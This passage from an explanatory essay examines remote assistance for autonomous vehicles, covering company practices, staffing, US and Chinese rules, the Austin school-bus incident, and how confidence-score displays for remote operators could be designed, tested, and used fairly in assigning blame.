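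| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths; a specialist team can prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path |

None of the seven letters mentions showing remote staff how confident the planner is. Motional comes fairly close to the arrangement in the clinic example, because its car stops and sends a description of the situation and a proposed plan for approval. Zoox's staff can see the vehicle's planned actions. The companies keep many details of their tools secret, so one of them may display a confidence score, but there is no public evidence that any of them does.

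The vehicles still need a rule for deciding when to ask for help. According to Waymo's letter, its cars may ask even when they could confidently proceed, and they resolve most requests themselves before anyone answers. This is one way to use a sensitive threshold without overwhelming the staff, because agents spend no time on a request that the car withdraws before they open it.

Waymo reported about 70 agents on duty for 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent, though not every car is on the road at once. This staffing also limits how much help each trip can get. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, and Waymo was giving more than 400,000 rides a week at the time. That leaves less than two minutes of agent time per ride, including the time agents spend waiting for requests or checking whether a car is clean. A three-minute explanation would therefore have to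 be very rare.

According to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*, Chinese regulators long wanted far more staff, with one remote safety operator for every three vehicles, but they have since loosened the rule.

The United States had no federal standards for remote assistance as of March 2026, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. All seven companies Markey asked refused to say how often their staff intervene. He urged federal safety officials to investigate, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

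Some narrower rules exist. Zoox says it follows California's training requirements for remote staff, and Nuro says the state reviews its California assistants before adding them to Nuro's permits. Zoox also has a federal exemption that allows remote guidance and sets training and reporting requirements. An industry consortium has published a best-practice guide, and the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo against it in 2025. As the companies describe them, none of these rules requires a vehicle to show or explain its confidence.

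Much of the public argument concerns latency, the signal delay between the vehicle and its remote operator. Senator Markey's office found average one-way delays from 100 milliseconds to at least 300. A delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. But when the operator only gives advice, reading and thinking take far longer than the signal does. In the table of waiting times above, five extra seconds of reading affect the wait much more than the difference in signal delay between Michigan and the Philippines.

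### One question about a school bus

What a car does next can depend on a one-word answer from a remote agent. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and there was no crash.

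The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo had already issued a recall in December, after Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year.

All seven companies told the senator that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, and his office says this case casts doubt on that. A vehicle can reject advice to drive into a wall because it can detect the wall, but it is much harder for it to reject a wrong answer about something it already had low confidence about.

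Suppose the car estimates a 50 per cent chance that the signals are active, and the agent is right 99 per cent of the time. After she answers "no", there is still a 1 per cent chance that children are boarding. If passing the bus illegally is 1,000 times as bad as waiting unnecessarily, the car should go only when that chance is below about 0.1 per cent. One answer from even a very reliable agent isn't enough, so the car should keep waiting or ask someone else.

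A display for this job should show the car's own estimate, the picture it is based on, and what the car will do after each answer. An agent who sees "No: car will pass the bus" has more reason to check the picture again.

Confidence scores are less useful for some of remote staff's other work. After a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, an agent called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. She needed a clear view of the scene and a safe place to send the car more than she needed a confidence score.

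### After the mission

After the trip, an analyst can use methods that are too slow for an operator, such as full feature attribution. She can also add the timber to the planner's map and rescore the trip, the same check the supervisor could make for the closed bridge.

For this she needs a record of what the supervisor saw, including the exact score, the standard, the explanation and how long they were on the screen. Otherwise a later version of the software may produce a clearer explanation than the one the supervisor saw.

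Several companies already collect much of this. May Mobility records its assistants' screens during their shifts and turns poorly handled requests into training simulations. Motional can use plans that a person has reviewed as training data for its vehicles. Waymo logs every interaction and audits them regularly.

Motional's records also show why it is useful to sort requests by cause. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 per cent by early 2026. If the number of other requests had stayed the same, obstacle requests would have fallen by more than 99 per cent. But other requests may have increased, so the shares alone don't show how much less help the cars needed.

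The clinic's company could check whether its low scores are right by occasionally sending a low-scoring van to deliver leaflets that nobody needs urgently. If most of those vans arrive on time, the score is too pessimistic. This test is reasonable when lateness is the only risk, but it would be reckless when the low score reflects a danger to other people on the road.

### Does a low score shift the blame?

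Showing a score can make it easier to blame the operator. If she sends the van at a score of 0.75 and it arrives late, the company can say she knew the risk. It can also blame her for holding the van if the clinic runs out of blood, since the van would probably have made it. A cautious manufacturer could set the scores low on purpose so that it can always say it gave a warning.

Some evidence suggests that asking people to intervene makes them feel more responsible. Andersson and Othman (2026), in *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, had 33 people supervise a simulated ground vehicle. Participants felt significantly more responsible when the vehicle sent them takeover requests than when it ran without their input, but their mental workload didn't rise to match. Feeling more responsible may be good if it keeps operators attentive, but it is unfair if they feel responsible for failures they had no real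 chance to prevent.

The school-bus case shows how quickly one person can be blamed. Within days of the NTSB's account, the trade magazine School Bus Fleet published *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). The agent did give the wrong answer, but Waymo designed the question and its software acted on the reply. The headline also came long before any full finding about the cause, since Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the board's final report to take 12 to 24 months.

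Hiding the score wouldn't solve this, because the supervisor would still have to approve the trip and would know less about it. A record of the score can also protect her. If she sent the van at 0.8 when the break-even point was 0.7 and the trip went badly, the log shows that she made the right decision and was unlucky.

That protection works only if the company judges decisions by what the operator knew at the time. A supervisor reprimanded for every late van will start holding vans at 0.8, and sometimes at 0.9. Waymo measures its agents' correctness and handling time, and withdraws an agent's certification after a mistake until she has retrained. Those rules may suit questions with a clear right answer, such as whether a bus has its signals on, but they would work badly for forecasts.

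The company should also take responsibility for what it controls, including the threshold and the number of vehicles per operator. If an alert waits a minute because the operator is dealing with 19 other vehicles, the delay is a staffing problem. It also isn't fair to blame a safety driver for failing to act on a warning that appears one second before a crash. The objection is strongest against scores that arrive too late or leave the operator nothing useful to do, and much weaker when she has time, authority and a real alternative.

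### Testing the display before use

*Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams*, by Norton, Admoni and colleagues, lists measures for each step between the robot's assessment and the person's understanding of it. They include how well predicted completion times match actual ones, how long the message takes to convey, and whether the person can tell from it what to expect next, as well as workload and trust. A display can do well on one of these and fail on another, so a single satisfaction survey isn't enough.

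The company can check the scores against past trips and the explanations against the planner before it involves any operators. There is no point in asking operators whether they like the screen if the scores are badly wrong or the explanations are unfaithful to the planner.

Next, trained supervisors should work realistic shifts that combine the two experiments suggested earlier. Everyone would see the same scores, only half would see the explanations, and some trips would involve a fact the planner lacks. Each supervisor should oversee the full number of vehicles, with some alerts arriving in bursts, because a display that works well for one van may fail with 20. Supervisors should also be able to act on what they see, unlike the people who watched the recorded drone missions.

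Testing whether explanations help operators catch real problems is difficult because such problems are rare. Suppose operators miss 10 per cent of real problems with the score alone, and the company hopes that explanations will halve that rate. A reliable test would need about 430 real problems with each display, one showing the score alone and the other adding an explanation. If only 2 per cent of situations are real problems, the test would need more than 21,000 situations per display.

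The obvious shortcut in a study is to include more problems. Andersson and Othman, for example, had the drone's information conflict with the ground vehicle's in half of the cases. This is a good test of whether people can resolve a conflict when one appears, but it can't show whether they will still be paying attention after a week in which five out of six alerts were false.

The company therefore also needs a longer trial at the natural rate. It can run the new display beside the existing one for several weeks. Operators would answer the new display's alerts, but the vehicles would not act on those answers. The company should include a few recorded incidents whose correct answers it already knows. Before the trial starts, it should write down how many missed problems, or how long a queue, would lead it to leave out the explanations.
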